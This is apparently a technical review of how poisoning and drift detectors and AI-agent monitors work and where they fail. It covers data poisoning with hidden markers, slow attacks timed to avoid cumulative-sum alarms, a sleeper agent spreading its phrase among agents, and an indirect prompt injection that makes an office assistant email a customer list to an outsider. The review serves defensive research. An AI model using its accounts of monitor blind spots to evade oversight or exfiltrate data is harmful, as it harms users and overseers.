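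*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) presents a defence that measures the spread of the data using medians, which a few extreme values barely affect. This suits attacks that inject bursts of junk data. But a median still shifts when most of the data changes. Legitimate learning often causes such a change, and so does an attack that has spread from one agent to most of the others. Newer detectors, such as the malware drift detectors examined in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026), may have similar weaknesses.

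#### When the attacker supplies only some of the data

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how far an attacker can shift what a simple detector accepts. The detector treats each web request as a point and keeps track of the centre of the points it has accepted. It flags any new point further than a radius r from the centre. The attacker can send new requests but can't alter old ones. His best strategy is to place each point exactly on the edge of the allowed region, in the direction he wants the centre to move. The detector accepts the point, and the centre moves slightly towards it.

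Let n be the number of points the detector starts with, i the number the attacker adds, and D the distance the centre moves, measured in radii. If the detector remembers every point and the attacker supplies all the new ones, D is at most ln(1 + i/n). If it keeps only n points' worth of data, D can reach i/n. For a detector that starts with 1,000 points, the attacker needs at least this many:

| Distance to move the centre | Detector remembers everything | Detector has a moving window |
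|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 2 radii | 6,389 | 2,000 |
| 5 radii | 147,413 | 5,000 |
| 10 radii | about 22 million | 10,000 |

A long memory therefore protects well against large shifts but prevents the detector from keeping up with legitimate change, an early version of the learning-security trade-off.

The attacker's position is much worse if he supplies only a share ν of the new data. Each of his points pushes the centre forward by r/n. Each legitimate point pulls it back, on average, by D × r/n, so the pull grows as the centre moves away. The push and the pull balance when ν = (1 − ν)D. On average, then, the centre can never move further than

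D = ν/(1 − ν),

however long the attack lasts. With 5% of the data, an attacker can move the centre by about a twentieth of a radius, and with 20% by a quarter. He needs half the data to move it by a full radius.

This calculation assumes the detector keeps accepting legitimate points. If the centre moves far enough, the detector may start rejecting some of them, and they then pull the centre back less. Kloft and Laskov add a safeguard. If the detector rejects more than a share α of legitimate points, it stops learning and returns to an earlier safe state. The limit then becomes (ν + α(1 − ν))/((1 − ν)(1 − α)). With ν at 10% and α at 0.5%, it is 0.117 radii, barely above the 0.111 from the simpler formula.

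They tested the formulas on real web traffic with 20 kinds of attack. These attacks were only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the detector's boundary, so hiding them required control of about 5% to 15% of the traffic. For one attack on a Microsoft web server, they calculated that the attacker would need 15.2%. In simulation, the attack failed with 14% and succeeded with 16%. The formula was accurate, but how well the detector protects a system depends on how different the attack is from normal traffic and how much traffic there is. A busy public website receives so much that supplying 15% would be expensive, while an agent that deals with ten suppliers could receive 10% of its documents from one of them.

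Different assumptions about the data the attacker doesn't supply explain the apparent conflict between Kloft and Laskov's limit, which holds however long an attack lasts, and Helm and colleagues' theorem, which relies on a long attack. Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker can't influence the legitimate points, which keep pulling the centre back. In the group of five agents, the sleeper agent at first supplied at most a fifth of the answers, but the other agents could learn its phrase and repeat it. Their answers then pushed the system further in the attacker's direction instead of pulling it back.

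The limit is therefore most useful where sources don't learn from one another. A company that trains an assistant on customers' ratings could cap each customer's share of the ratings. The cap would fail if the attacker could open many accounts, or if the assistant's altered answers changed how other customers rated it.

### Cumulative-sum charts

A 3σ chart judges each value separately, so 50 slightly high values in a row cause no alarm. A cumulative-sum chart adds up these small differences. JMP, which makes statistics software, describes a one-sided version. The sum C starts at zero and changes at each step according to

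Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + zₜ − a),

where z is how far the new value is above its target, in standard deviations, and a is an allowance for ordinary variation. The chart raises an alarm when C exceeds a threshold h. A matching sum can track falls.

With the common settings a = 0.5 and h = 5, a permanent rise of 1σ in S makes C grow by about 0.5 a step, and the alarm comes after about 10 steps on average. A 3σ chart would take about 44 steps. According to SAS's *XCHART Statement*, a guide to the company's charting software, cumulative-sum charts are more efficient for shifts of 0.5σ to 2σ. Course notes from Auburn University describe detecting gradual shifts as their main use.

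The statistician Donald Wheeler (2022) points out that these methods assume a process is already predictable and look for departures from a target value. A learning system has no obvious target, because its normal behaviour is supposed to change. This makes the methods less suited to catching a slow attack on such a system than they first seem.

In the earlier example, where S rises by 0.005σ a step, a chart with a fixed target would usually raise an alarm within about 150 steps. It would flag benign drift just as quickly. If the target is instead the mean of the last 200 steps, the newest value is about 0.5σ above it, which the allowance nearly cancels. Random variation alone is then enough to push C over the threshold about every 40 steps, compared with about every 470 steps when the system isn't changing. A team would therefore notice this attack, but it would also get an alarm about every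 40 steps from benign drift at the same speed.

The attacker can respond by slowing down. At 0.001σ a step, the newest value is only 0.1σ above the moving target, and the alarms come about every 350 steps. He now needs 10,000 steps to move the system 10σ instead of 2,000. The cumulative-sum chart therefore makes the attack take five times as long but doesn't stop it. The delay could matter if the company is likely to replace the system or cut off the attacker's access in the meantime.

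Helm and colleagues reach the same conclusion in general terms. A cumulative-sum chart with a moving reference retains evidence only from the period when a change was entering the window. They suggest running it alongside an ordinary moving chart, because an attack timed to avoid one may not avoid the other. Running both will also produce more false alarms.

### What a trusted fixed reference adds

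With a fixed reference, an attacker gains nothing by going slowly. Suppose a team reviews the system whenever its average behaviour has moved 3σ from the last approved version. In the earlier example, this means a review every 600 steps. An attacker who moves the system at a fifth of that speed faces a review only every 3,000 steps, but still faces one for every 3σ of movement.

The chart measures only distance, so the reviewer has to decide without its help whether the change was legitimate. If the reviewer approves a change that an attacker caused, that change becomes part of the new reference. If the attacker was active before the team recorded the original reference, there may be no clean version to go back to. A frozen copy of the system used as a reference has the same weakness.

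A fixed reference is more useful if the team decides in advance which behaviours should never change. In the simulation by Helm and colleagues, 40 of the 50 questions had permanent answers, and the agents normally got almost all of these right. A fixed minimum accuracy on those 40 would have raised few alarms while the agents learned new answers to the other 10. It would probably have caught the sleeper agent, because that agent gave its phrase in reply to both kinds of question.

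An attacker who knew about the check could leave the 40 alone and corrupt only the answers that were supposed to change. To catch that, the monitor would need current answers from a source the agents couldn't influence. For an agent that pays invoices, a team could lock the list of approved bank accounts and require a person to confirm any addition, while letting the agent adapt how it reads invoices and writes to suppliers. An attacker could still influence how the agent reads an invoice, perhaps so that it overpays an approved supplier, and checking payments against the list would not catch that.

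## Can drift detectors tell an attack from ordinary change?

Many security detectors are themselves learning systems. Malware classifiers train on files that analysts have labelled malicious or harmless, and fraud and intrusion classifiers train similarly on payments and network connections. These classifiers go out of date as attackers change their methods and everyone else changes their software and habits. In *Transcending TRANSCEND*, Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020) trained a well-known Android malware classifier on apps from 2014, and within a year it did worse than random guessing. A company can add a drift detector, a second program that checks whether new data still resemble the classifier's training data.

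### Two ways for data to change

A fraud classifier tries to predict y, whether a payment is fraudulent, from x, the facts the bank has about it, such as the amount, time, shop and device. The joint distribution of the two splits into two parts:

P(x, y) = P(y|x) P(x)

Here P(x) is how common each kind of payment is, and P(y|x) is how likely a payment of that kind is to be fraudulent. Data drift is a change in P(x). In December, for example, customers make more large purchases, but a large purchase may be no more likely to be fraudulent than in June.

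Concept drift is a change in P(y|x), the probability of a label given the input. Suppose a bank handles 10,000 payments a day for $50 gift cards. In March, ten of these each day are fraudulent. In April, a gang starts using stolen card numbers to buy the same gift cards, at the same shops and times as ordinary customers. Some ordinary customers happen to stop buying them, so there are still 10,000 such payments a day, but now 500 are fraudulent. The bank's fraud classifier has learned that these payments are safe and keeps approving them.

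No test that uses only x can detect what happened in April. The chance that such a test raises an alarm depends only on P(x), so if P(x) stays the same, that chance does too, however many payments the bank collects. Monitoring the classifier's scores or confidence doesn't help either, because the classifier calculates both from x. A real gang would probably not match customers so exactly. If no customers had stopped buying, gift-card payments would have risen by about 5%, but a shop's promotion could easily cause the same rise.

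Either kind of drift can be hostile or harmless:

| | No hostile party | Hostile party |
|---|---|---|
| Data drift | Customers spend more in December | A gang tries out stolen cards with thousands of tiny payments |
| Concept drift | The bank starts counting disputed subscriptions as fraud | A gang copies customers' gift-card purchases |

Real changes often mix the two. Barbero and colleagues also distinguish a third kind, a change in P(y), the overall share of malicious cases. They note that it can be extremely hard to tell how much each kind contributes to a classifier's errors, and that security researchers usually call all of them concept drift. The term applies whether or not an attacker caused the change. *METANOIA* (2025), which presents an intrusion detector for individual computers, uses it for a change in a user's harmless behaviour, such as a move to a new work environment. *Thwarting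 Cybersecurity Attacks with Explainable Concept Drift* (2024) uses it for the effect of a cyberattack.

Harmless causes of drift are common. Raff, Ashkenazi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cybersecurity is the True Frontier for Generative AI Success or Failure* that a new operating system version can make nearly the same source code produce a very different program file. Company networks also change daily as staff add users and alter systems.

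### An experiment with altered fraud labels

The bank in the example could detect the gang if it knew which payments were fraudulent, but it usually learns this days or weeks later, when customers report charges they didn't make. In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov (2026) tested what a monitor can detect in the meantime. He used a public set of 590,540 online payments made over about six months, of which 3.5% were fraudulent. He trained a simple classifier on the first 30 days and ran the monitor on each of the next five 30-day windows. The monitor measured changes in 52 features of the payments and in the classifier's scores and uncertainty. It combined these with the age and completeness of the available fraud labels, but didn't use the labels themselves.

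Solozobov first added random noise to three of the features, and the monitor detected the change in all five windows, as it did when he both added noise and altered some labels. Then he left the payments unchanged and relabelled a growing number of frauds as legitimate, so the observed fraud rate fell from 3.6% in the first window to 0.2% in the fifth. The monitor detected nothing in any window. By the fifth, a version of the same score that did use the labels had fallen to 0.008, compared with 0.167 without the relabelling.

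The monitor was certain to fail because the relabelling changed nothing it measured. The experiment illustrates this blind spot but can't show how often it matters in practice. The relabelling also lowered P(y), so it wasn't a pure case of concept drift. It isn't a good model of a gang evading a classifier either, because that would increase fraud. Here fraud seemed to disappear, as it might if customers stopped reporting it or someone tampered with the records.

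The test also made detection easier than it would be for a bank. Solozobov counted a detection whenever the monitor's score for a window differed by more than 0.05 from its score for the same window without the added change. A bank doesn't have an unaltered copy of this month's payments to compare with. Even with nothing added, the monitor's score fell from 0.751 to 0.294 over the five windows, mainly because the labels became older and less complete.

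He lists seven types of indirect evidence and built three of them. Some of the others, such as customer complaints or the first few fraud reports, could reveal concept drift because they carry information about y. The bank could also pay for labels. If investigators checked 100 random gift-card payments, they would find two or more frauds 96% of the time in April, but 0.5% in March. They would have to suspect gift cards first, or check about 1,000 payments of all kinds to include 100 gift-card payments.

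### How CADE and Transcendent choose files for review

Malware takes longer to label. According to Raff and colleagues, an experienced analyst can take hours to weeks to examine one program in detail. Analysts therefore often use drift detectors to choose which files to examine.

Yang, Guo and colleagues, in *CADE* (2021), introduced a detector based on a file's distance from the centre of each known class. It works as follows:

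1. Collect labelled examples of every known class, such as several families of malware.
2. Train a neural network to reduce each file's features to a short list of numbers, so that files from the same class end up close together and files from different classes far apart. In one experiment it reduced 1,340 features to seven numbers.
3. Find the centre of each class i, measure how far each training file is from it, and take the median of these distances, mᵢ.
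4. Measure how much the distances vary: MADᵢ = b × median(|d − mᵢ|), where d is each training file's distance in turn and b is a constant.
5. For a new file at distance dᵢ from the centre, calculate Aᵢ = |dᵢ − mᵢ| / MADᵢ.
6. Flag the file as drifting if Aᵢ is above 3.5 for every class.

CADE then ranks the flagged files by their distance from the nearest centre, so that analysts can start with the strangest.

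In their 2026 study of attacks on drift detectors, Yang, Lie and Papernot describe the formula differently. They divide by b × mᵢ, which uses the median distance itself instead of the median deviation from it. The two versions can give opposite answers. Suppose the median distance in a class is 10, the median deviation is 0.5 and b is 1. A new file at distance 13 scores 3/0.5 = 6 by the original formula, well above the threshold, but 3/10 = 0.3 by the later one. Only the original accounts for how much distances within the class normally vary. However, it would also give a file exactly at the centre of the class a score of 10/0.5 = 20, even though such a file is highly typical.

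CADE's developers tested it by leaving one class at a time out of the training data and checking whether CADE flagged that class when it appeared in testing. They did this with eight families of Android malware and, separately, with three kinds of network attack. CADE's average F1 score, which combines precision with the share of drifting samples found, was 0.96 in both tests. An earlier detector, Transcend, scored 0.80 on the malware and 0.65 on the network attacks.

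The class they left out was always an attack. The tests therefore show that CADE is good at recognising something new, but not that it can separate a new attack from a new kind of harmless activity, which could be just as far from every known centre. In one test, CADE's precision fell to 82% because it also flagged new variants of two known malware families, which looked very different from the few examples in the training data.

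CADE can also list the features that distinguish a flagged file from its nearest class, and the method in *Thwarting Cybersecurity Attacks with Explainable Concept Drift* identifies which features have drifted. An analyst can start from these features when looking for the cause.

#### Transcendent's p-values

Barbero and colleagues built Transcendent, an improved version of Transcend. It checks whether an app is typical of the class that the classifier has put it in. A nonconformity score, α, measures how unlike the rest of the class an app is. The p-value is then the share of earlier apps in the class that were at least as unusual:

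p = (number of earlier apps with α ≥ α of the new app) / (number of earlier apps)

If the classifier labels an app harmless, and 12 of 1,000 earlier harmless apps were at least as unusual, the app's p-value is 0.012. When the p-value is below the threshold for that class, Transcendent withholds the classifier's decision and sets the app aside. A second score, called confidence, is 1 minus the highest p-value for any other class, so it is low when the app would also fit another class.

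The p-values come from conformal prediction, a statistical method that assumes the order of old and new examples makes no statistical difference. If this assumption holds, only about 5% of the apps in a class should have a p-value of 0.05 or less. A much larger share is evidence of drift, whatever its cause.

Barbero and colleagues tested Transcendent on about 259,000 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, using the first year for training and setting the thresholds. In two of its three versions, the F1 score for the apps it didn't set aside stayed above 0.8 for two years. Every malicious app that those versions set aside would otherwise have passed as harmless. Transcendent set aside about 26 apps a day on average. The researchers compare their planned rate with an estimate that an average company can label 80 samples a day. That estimate must be based on fairly quick checks, since at two hours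 each, 26 apps would keep six or seven analysts busy all day.

The share of harmless apps that Transcendent set aside stayed fairly steady over the years, so the researchers concluded that the classifier had got worse mostly because of changes in malware rather than in harmless apps. They could tell because they already had a label for every app, but a company would have to review the apps first to get those labels.

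### When the attacker targets both programs

With a drift detector in place, an attacker has to fool the classifier and also avoid human review. Yang, Lie and Papernot tested how hard this is on one set of Windows files and one of Android apps. They assumed that a reviewer examined the 500 most drifted samples from a month's intake, about 8% of the Windows files and 12% of the Android apps, and judged every one correctly. An attack succeeded only if the classifier classified a malicious file as harmless and the file stayed out of the 500. The attacker knew a tenth of the training data. They averaged the results over 30 runs.

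The classifier alone was easy to fool. With the smallest alterations tested, it labelled 78% to 79% of malicious Windows files and 71% to 72% of malicious Android apps as harmless. With the largest alterations, it mislabelled about 95% or more.

Against CADE, alterations past a certain size could lower the attacker's combined success rate, because a heavily altered file no longer resembled anything in the training data and so moved up the reviewer's list. Transcendent was more vulnerable to large alterations. In this study, it judged how typical a file was by its distance from the boundary between harmless and malicious files, so a heavily altered file could look typical if it was far on the harmless side. On the Windows files, the attacks succeeded much more often when Transcendent used the classifier's internal representation of a file than when it used one trained in CADE's way.

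The researchers also tried data poisoning. They added harmless files with a hidden marker to the retraining data, so that the classifier would learn to pass malware carrying the same marker. With 1,000 such files in the Windows data, 91% to 100% of marked malware got past the classifier alone. Against the classifier and CADE together, adding more files could make the attack less successful, because CADE's network has limited room near the centre of the harmless class to keep the planted files distinguishable from one another. In one test, the average distance of marked files from that centre rose from 1.15 to 2.33 as the number of planted files rose from 100 to 1,000. The distance did not rise with a larger network, so the protection depended partly on the network being small.

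A more careful reviewer would not have stopped the poisoning, because the planted files were harmless programs and the reviewer labelled them correctly. Only the purpose of adding them was hostile, and neither the input x nor the label y records that purpose.

### Attempts to separate hostile from natural drift

Korycki and Krawczyk (2020) argued in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* that existing drift detectors couldn't tell real drift from drift faked by an attacker, because the detectors only measured how much the data had changed. They described two kinds of attack. In the first, the attacker inserts individual corrupted examples, which can slow or exaggerate the classifier's response to a real change. In the second, the inserted examples form a plausible false pattern, which can make the classifier adapt to a change that never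 happened. These examples are harder to filter out because they are consistent with one another and don't look like outliers.

Their own detector is a small neural network that learns to reproduce recent data together with their labels. If its errors rise, the data have probably changed. The training method limits the influence of corrupted examples, so the detector should respond to real drift and ignore the attack. They found it robust to false drift injected into data streams, including streams with few labels.

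To separate attacks from real drift, Korycki and Krawczyk assume that real drift becomes more common over time, while attacks come and go and make up a small part of the data. This is reasonable for a short burst of poisoned examples. But a weekend sale is also brief and could be mistaken for an attack, and an attacker who slowly increases his share of the data, as in the attacks on moving baselines, would look like real drift. The detector therefore uses persistence and volume as a substitute for intent. *Learn to Adapt* (2022) also tests a security drift detector by injecting poisoned samples, and measures how much accuracy it loses. This tests robustness, and a detector could pass without being able to identify which changes were attacks.

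An attacker can also exploit the defender's need for labels. Korycki and Krawczyk point out that false drift uses up the labelling budget even when the expert recognises every example as fake. If a company can review 500 files a month and an attacker submits 400 strange but harmless ones, the company may be able to review only 100 others.

*METANOIA* identifies a circular problem in detectors that keep learning. Such a detector has to leave malicious activity out of its new training data, or it may learn to treat an attack as normal. But if it could already recognise that activity reliably, it wouldn't need the rest of the detection process.

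#### Network traffic in 2026

Two studies from September 2026 deal with drift in network traffic, and neither sorts it by cause. *Navigating the Latent Manifold* (2026) warns that even subtle changes in harmless traffic can sharply increase false alarms. Its system looks for drift without labels by measuring how well new traffic fits its learned clusters, then updates the detector automatically. If a new video-calling service and a new attack both produce unfamiliar traffic, a measure of fit alone can't show which one the system should adapt to.

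Michel, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* that waiting for drift and then reacting is especially unsuitable for attack detection, because the attacker chooses when to change. They instead look for features that stay stable over time. An attacker who scans a network has to contact many machines whichever tool he uses, so the pattern of connections should change less than details such as packet size. In the last period of tests on recorded traffic, their measure of how well detection held up was 0.60 with the most stable features and 0.38 with standard traffic features.

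Monitoring features that harmless change rarely affects seems more promising than classifying drift after it happens, because a sudden shift in such a feature is better evidence of an attack. But Michel and colleagues considered only attacks that create new connections, such as scans and floods of traffic. An intruder who uses a stolen account to reach the servers its owner normally uses might not change the pattern of connections.

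#### What each method needs

| Method | Labels | Delay | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solozobov's monitor | For training the classifier; none for detecting drift | Minutes to hours | To find the cause of an alarm |
| CADE | Examples of every known class | Flags each file on arrival; review follows | Ranked list of flagged files |
| Transcendent | For training and setting thresholds | Checks each app on arrival; review follows | About 26 apps a day in the main test |
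| Korycki and Krawczyk's detector | For at least part of the incoming data | A batch of data, plus the wait for labels | To supply the labels |
| *Navigating the Latent Manifold* | None for detecting drift | Time to collect enough traffic to compare | None before the automatic update |
| Michel and colleagues' features | Past traffic with known attacks | None, since it doesn't wait for drift | None for drift |

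The methods that respond fastest don't use new labels, so a company that retrains on whatever they flag may be training on an attack. It could wait until people have labelled the new data before training on them. Raff and colleagues say that labelling takes hours at best, and that recent data are much more useful than older data for stopping current threats. Waiting therefore leaves the classifier weaker against new attacks. It also wouldn't keep out the harmless files in Yang, Lie and Papernot's poisoning experiment, because those files already had the correct labels.

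## Does judging whole sequences of agent actions separate attacks better?

An attacker who hijacks an AI agent can often steal data using only actions the agent has permission to take. Reading a file, opening a connection and sending a message are all routine, but they cause harm when combined with the wrong data or recipient. Some monitors therefore judge an agent's whole sequence of tool calls instead of each call separately.

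### A theft made of permitted steps

Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, gives a simple example, in which an agent reads a sensitive file with one tool and emails the contents with another. Plenty of honest office work consists of the same two calls. Suppose that an office assistant can read its user's email and the company's files:

| Event | Legitimate session | Hostile session |
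|---|---|---|
| User's request | Read this morning's email, then send the customer list to the auditor at an address the user types in | Summarise this morning's email |
| Agent reads the email | Ordinary messages | One message hides an instruction to send the customer list to an outside address |
| Agent reads the customer list | Permitted | Permitted |
| **Agent emails the list** | **To the address the user typed** | **To the address in the hidden instruction** |

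The agent uses the same tools in the same order in both sessions. The sessions differ in the last event, because in the hostile one the address came from a message an outsider wrote. A monitor that logs only tool names will record two identical sessions.

Zavrak measured how much the content of the calls matters, using a public collection of agent sessions with and without attacks. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random attack a higher score than a random harmless session, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A detector that used tool names and other surface details had an AUROC of 0.64, and one that used the text of the calls and responses had 0.92. But in one test, the text-based detector found just 37% of the attacks that changed only a tool's input, such as a file path or an address.

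A monitor that looks for suspicious sequences can also flag ordinary work. Del Rosario (2026), in *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, trained a language model mostly on examples of attacks and tested it on 30 sessions. The model classified 10 of the 15 harmless sessions as malicious, including one in which agents queried a database, made a PDF and emailed the report. Yet it rated a session that read a system's account file and then contacted an attacker's site as only "suspicious".

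### How a sequence monitor works

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SKYNET*, describe a monitor that learns from harmless sessions alone. It works as follows:

1. Record each step of a session, including plans, tool calls, messages between agents, and errors. Note which role the agent had, which tool it used and whether the step succeeded.
2. Turn the record into a graph. Each step is a point, and links show which step came next, who delegated work to whom, and where data moved from one step to another.
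3. Make altered copies of each harmless graph. Some copies change only unimportant details, such as the order of two independent steps. Others break one regularity, for example by taking data from an unusual source or repeating a failed step too many times.
4. Train two neural networks, one on the content of the steps and one on the shape of the graph, to place the first sort of copy near the original and the broken copies far away. Together they turn each session into a list of numbers, z.
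5. Sort the harmless sessions into 150 clusters and find the centre of each, cₖ.
6. Score a new session by its squared distance from the nearest centre, S = minₖ ‖z − cₖ‖².
7. Raise an alarm if S is above a threshold that fewer than 1% of the harmless training sessions exceed.

Skynet needs many clusters because harmless work takes many forms. With a single cluster centre, the share of abnormal sessions it detected fell from 94.8% to 65.6%.

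Tracing where data went is harder than the diagram suggests. Zavrak's software links two calls if the beginning of one tool's response, or one of its first few longer words, reappears in the input to a later call. It ignores responses of more than 1,000 characters to avoid accidental matches, so it would not link a long customer list to the email that sent it out. This limitation had little effect on his results because his best detector used only the text and ignored the links.

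### Skynet's results

Zhang and colleagues trained Skynet on 4,494 harmless sessions in which agents did simulated household tasks, science experiments and online shopping. They tested it on 562 more of these and on 808 abnormal sessions from three other collections:

| Collection | Abnormal sessions | Share Skynet found |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench (attacks) | 111 | 100% |
| AgentErrorBench (agents' own mistakes) | 200 | 100% |
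| ATBench (attacks and mistakes) | 497 | 82.7% |
| All three | 808 | 89.4% |

Skynet wrongly flagged five of the 562 harmless sessions, or 0.89%. Guardian, one of six earlier detectors, did slightly better on the first two collections, with a single false alarm, but found only 18% of the abnormal sessions in ATBench. F-GAE, another of the six, found 84% of those, slightly more than Skynet, but flagged 2.1% of harmless sessions.

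All the harmless sessions behind these figures came from one collection and all the abnormal ones from others, so Skynet may partly have learned to recognise the collection. For example, ATBench involves more than 2,000 tools, few of which an agent would meet in a shopping simulation. ATBench also contains about 500 safe sessions, which would have made a much better test, but Zhang and colleagues don't report results for them.

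Zavrak did use them, with his own detectors, which he trained on both safe and unsafe sessions. The simpler detectors had AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.78 and flagged 21% to 31% of the safe sessions. His best AUROC rose to 0.99 when he pooled several collections, but the pool also contained easier attacks, and he warned that his detector might be exploiting differences between the sources. Skynet may be better than Zavrak's detectors, but it probably wouldn't match its 0.89% on the same test.

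Zhang and colleagues assume that a company has a representative record of harmless sessions, and that an attacker can't forge an agent's identity or alter the records. The first assumption is hard to meet for a learning system. As Richard and colleagues point out, an agent that keeps memories is a different system to test each week, even if nobody has announced a change. Skynet's harmless test sessions came from the same collection as its training sessions, so the experiment doesn't show how many false alarms an agent would cause after learning to work differently.

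Skynet also does not distinguish attacks from faults. It applies one threshold to both, and it flagged all 46 sessions in which an agent's only recorded failure was an inefficient plan. It detected only 74% of cases of indirect prompt injection, the attack in the office example. Zhang and colleagues say these sessions were among those that most closely resembled harmless work.

### A separate baseline for each goal

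Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *MI9*, try to allow for legitimate change by keeping a separate baseline for each of an agent's goals. An agent that moves from paying invoices to answering customers should use different tools, so the monitor shouldn't compare the new work with the old. Within one goal, MI9 measures change with the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2

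Here P is the share of calls that went to each tool in the baseline, and Q is the share in recent activity. The result is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two periods have no tools in common.

Suppose that an agent normally spends 50% of its calls reading invoices, 30% looking up suppliers and 20% making payments. Four changes would give these scores:

| Change | Divergence |
|---|---|
| The company replaces the supplier lookup tool with a new one | 0.30 |
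| Uploads to an unknown site replace some invoice reading and make up 1 call in 20 | 0.026 |
| The same, but 1 call in 1,000 | 0.0005 |
| The agent pays a thief instead of a supplier | 0 |

The harmless change scores by far the highest because the divergence measures how much the agent's habits have changed, and a theft may need only one call. MI9 also compares the order of events, which could help with the uploads but not with the payment. Its thresholds adapt over a moving window, which exposes it to the learning-security trade-off.

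Wang and colleagues tested MI9 on 1,033 invented scenarios and reported that it detected 99.8% of violations. Google's Gemini models wrote the scenarios, generated the monitoring logs and marked the results. The reported "false positive rate" is the share of alarms that were false, so it isn't comparable with Skynet's. Wang and colleagues also didn't test the divergence measure separately from the rest of MI9, so the results can't show whether it distinguishes an attack from learning.

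### Tests in which something changes

Few researchers have tested these monitors on agents that change. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, reviewed 66 studies and found less coverage of threats that persist or develop over a long period. Where tests do include change, it is often only the harmful sort:

- *Recursive Governance* (2026) sends an agent to human review when its drift score passes a limit and flags it more seriously at 1.5 times that limit. This separated healthy from drifting agents perfectly in a simulation, but the healthy agents kept to the behaviour the monitor had already validated.
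- *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* (2025) added four kinds of change to simulated work, all of them problems, such as an agent departing from its assigned goal. The evaluation also used two weeks of logs from a real office assistant.
- *MCPShield* (2026) compares a tool server's recent behaviour with its earlier behaviour and asks a language model to score the change. The instructions tell the model that new tools and new web domains aren't malicious in themselves. The reported test used a drift attack.

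Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, came closer to testing harmless change. They trained detectors on AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 sessions written by a language model, then hid the names of some or all tools during testing so the detectors treated those tools as new. One detector that used the order of tool calls flagged 4.5% of harmless sessions when no names were hidden and 73.7% when all were.

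Hiding some tool names at random during training kept the rate between 5% and 7%, and the detector remained as good on familiar tools. A company can therefore prepare a detector for new tool names, but a real new tool may also change how the agent works, which hiding a name doesn't reproduce. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven earlier evaluations and found one, of a monitor called Praetor, that had replaced 20% of the tools in harmless sessions.

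Abbasi and colleagues' experiments also raise doubts about high scores on synthetic data. *DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) reported an F1 score of 0.983 on AgentDrift. When Abbasi and colleagues rebuilt that detector, its AUROC was 0.998 on AgentDrift but 0.48 on AgentDojo, a benchmark with recorded runs of real models. They found the text "2026" in 74% of AgentDrift's ordinary harmless training sessions and under 5% of the attacked ones, so a detector could do well by learning how the data had been written. An attacker can exploit such clues. When 1,200 characters were added to the planted text, the detector that used the order of calls went from finding 68% of attacks to finding none, although Abbasi and colleagues didn't check whether the longer attacks would still fool an agent.

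AlignmentCheck was the only monitor that did well on AgentDojo without training on it. It uses a language model to check whether the agent's latest action pursues a goal that the user didn't set. Its AUROC was 0.93, though its developer, Meta, had evaluated it on AgentDojo and may have refined it there. This approach seems better suited to learning systems because it compares an action with the user's request instead of the agent's past behaviour. If the user asks for a summary, a new way of producing it still serves the request, but emailing the customer list is unrelated to it.

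### Written rules on where data may go

A rule that bans sending confidential data to outside addresses needs no baseline of normal behaviour, so it still works after the agent has learned to behave differently. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) presents FIDES, a system that labels data by how confidential and trustworthy it is and keeps the labels attached as the agent works. One rule lets confidential data go only to authorised readers. Another blocks actions with serious consequences once the agent has read any untrusted data.

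The second rule stops the theft in the office example because the agent had read an outsider's email before it tried to send the list. It stops the legitimate session for the same reason. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) measured this side effect on AgentDojo. Agents completed 83.7% of harmless tasks with only the benchmark's own defence, but 33.2% under the FIDES rules.

They completed 62.5% under a different policy that checks where data came from. Such a policy could require that a recipient's address come from the user or the company's contacts. It would then allow the email to the auditor and block the one to the thief. But it would also block an honest request to send the list to "the address in Anna's email", unless Anna's messages counted as trusted.

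*Sapien* (2026) uses rules that depend on the task and on what the agent has already done and learned. In its evaluation, these rules tightly constrained even a fully hijacked agent without making it less useful. But the rules still have to be right, and *SPA* (2026) notes that when each tool has its own detailed policy, protection depends on those policies being correct and complete. For example, a ban on emailing the customer list won't stop an agent from sending it to an outsider in a calendar invitation if no rule covers invitations.

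*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes how systems can also make exceptions or look for a permitted way to finish the job. Asking a person to approve every exception is safer but quickly becomes tiresome. *Token-Flow Firewall* (2026) reports a test of 38 harmless cases in which three rival defences referred every case to a person, while its own system allowed 37 without asking anyone.

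Breaking a rule doesn't show that anyone attacked the system. *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a series of individually permitted actions can break a rule with no hostile input.

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that combines learned patterns with written checks. It first compares an action with patterns from past sessions, including where each value came from. If the result is unclear, it checks sensitive values against an approved list, and a language model judges the remaining cases against the user's request. The monitor blocked 94.3% of successful prompt injections and allowed 95.1% of harmless runs. However, the agent itself reports where each value came from, and a hijacked agent could report this wrongly. Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that these reports aren't fully trustworthy.

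### What an alarm would be worth

Many of these tests contain about as many attacks as harmless sessions, while a company would normally see far fewer attacks. Applying the base-rate calculation to the published results gives the precision at two more realistic attack rates:

| Monitor and test | Attacks found | Harmless sessions flagged | Precision if 2% are attacks | Precision if 0.1% are attacks |
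|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skynet, indirect prompt injections in ATBench | 74% | 0.9% | 63% | 8% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5, AgentDojo | 88% | 3.8% | 32% | 2% |
| Agent-Sentry, AgentDojo and a similar benchmark | 94% | 4.9% | 28% | 2% |
| Abbasi and colleagues' call-order detector, AgentDrift, all tools known | 68% | 4.5% | 24% | 1.5% |
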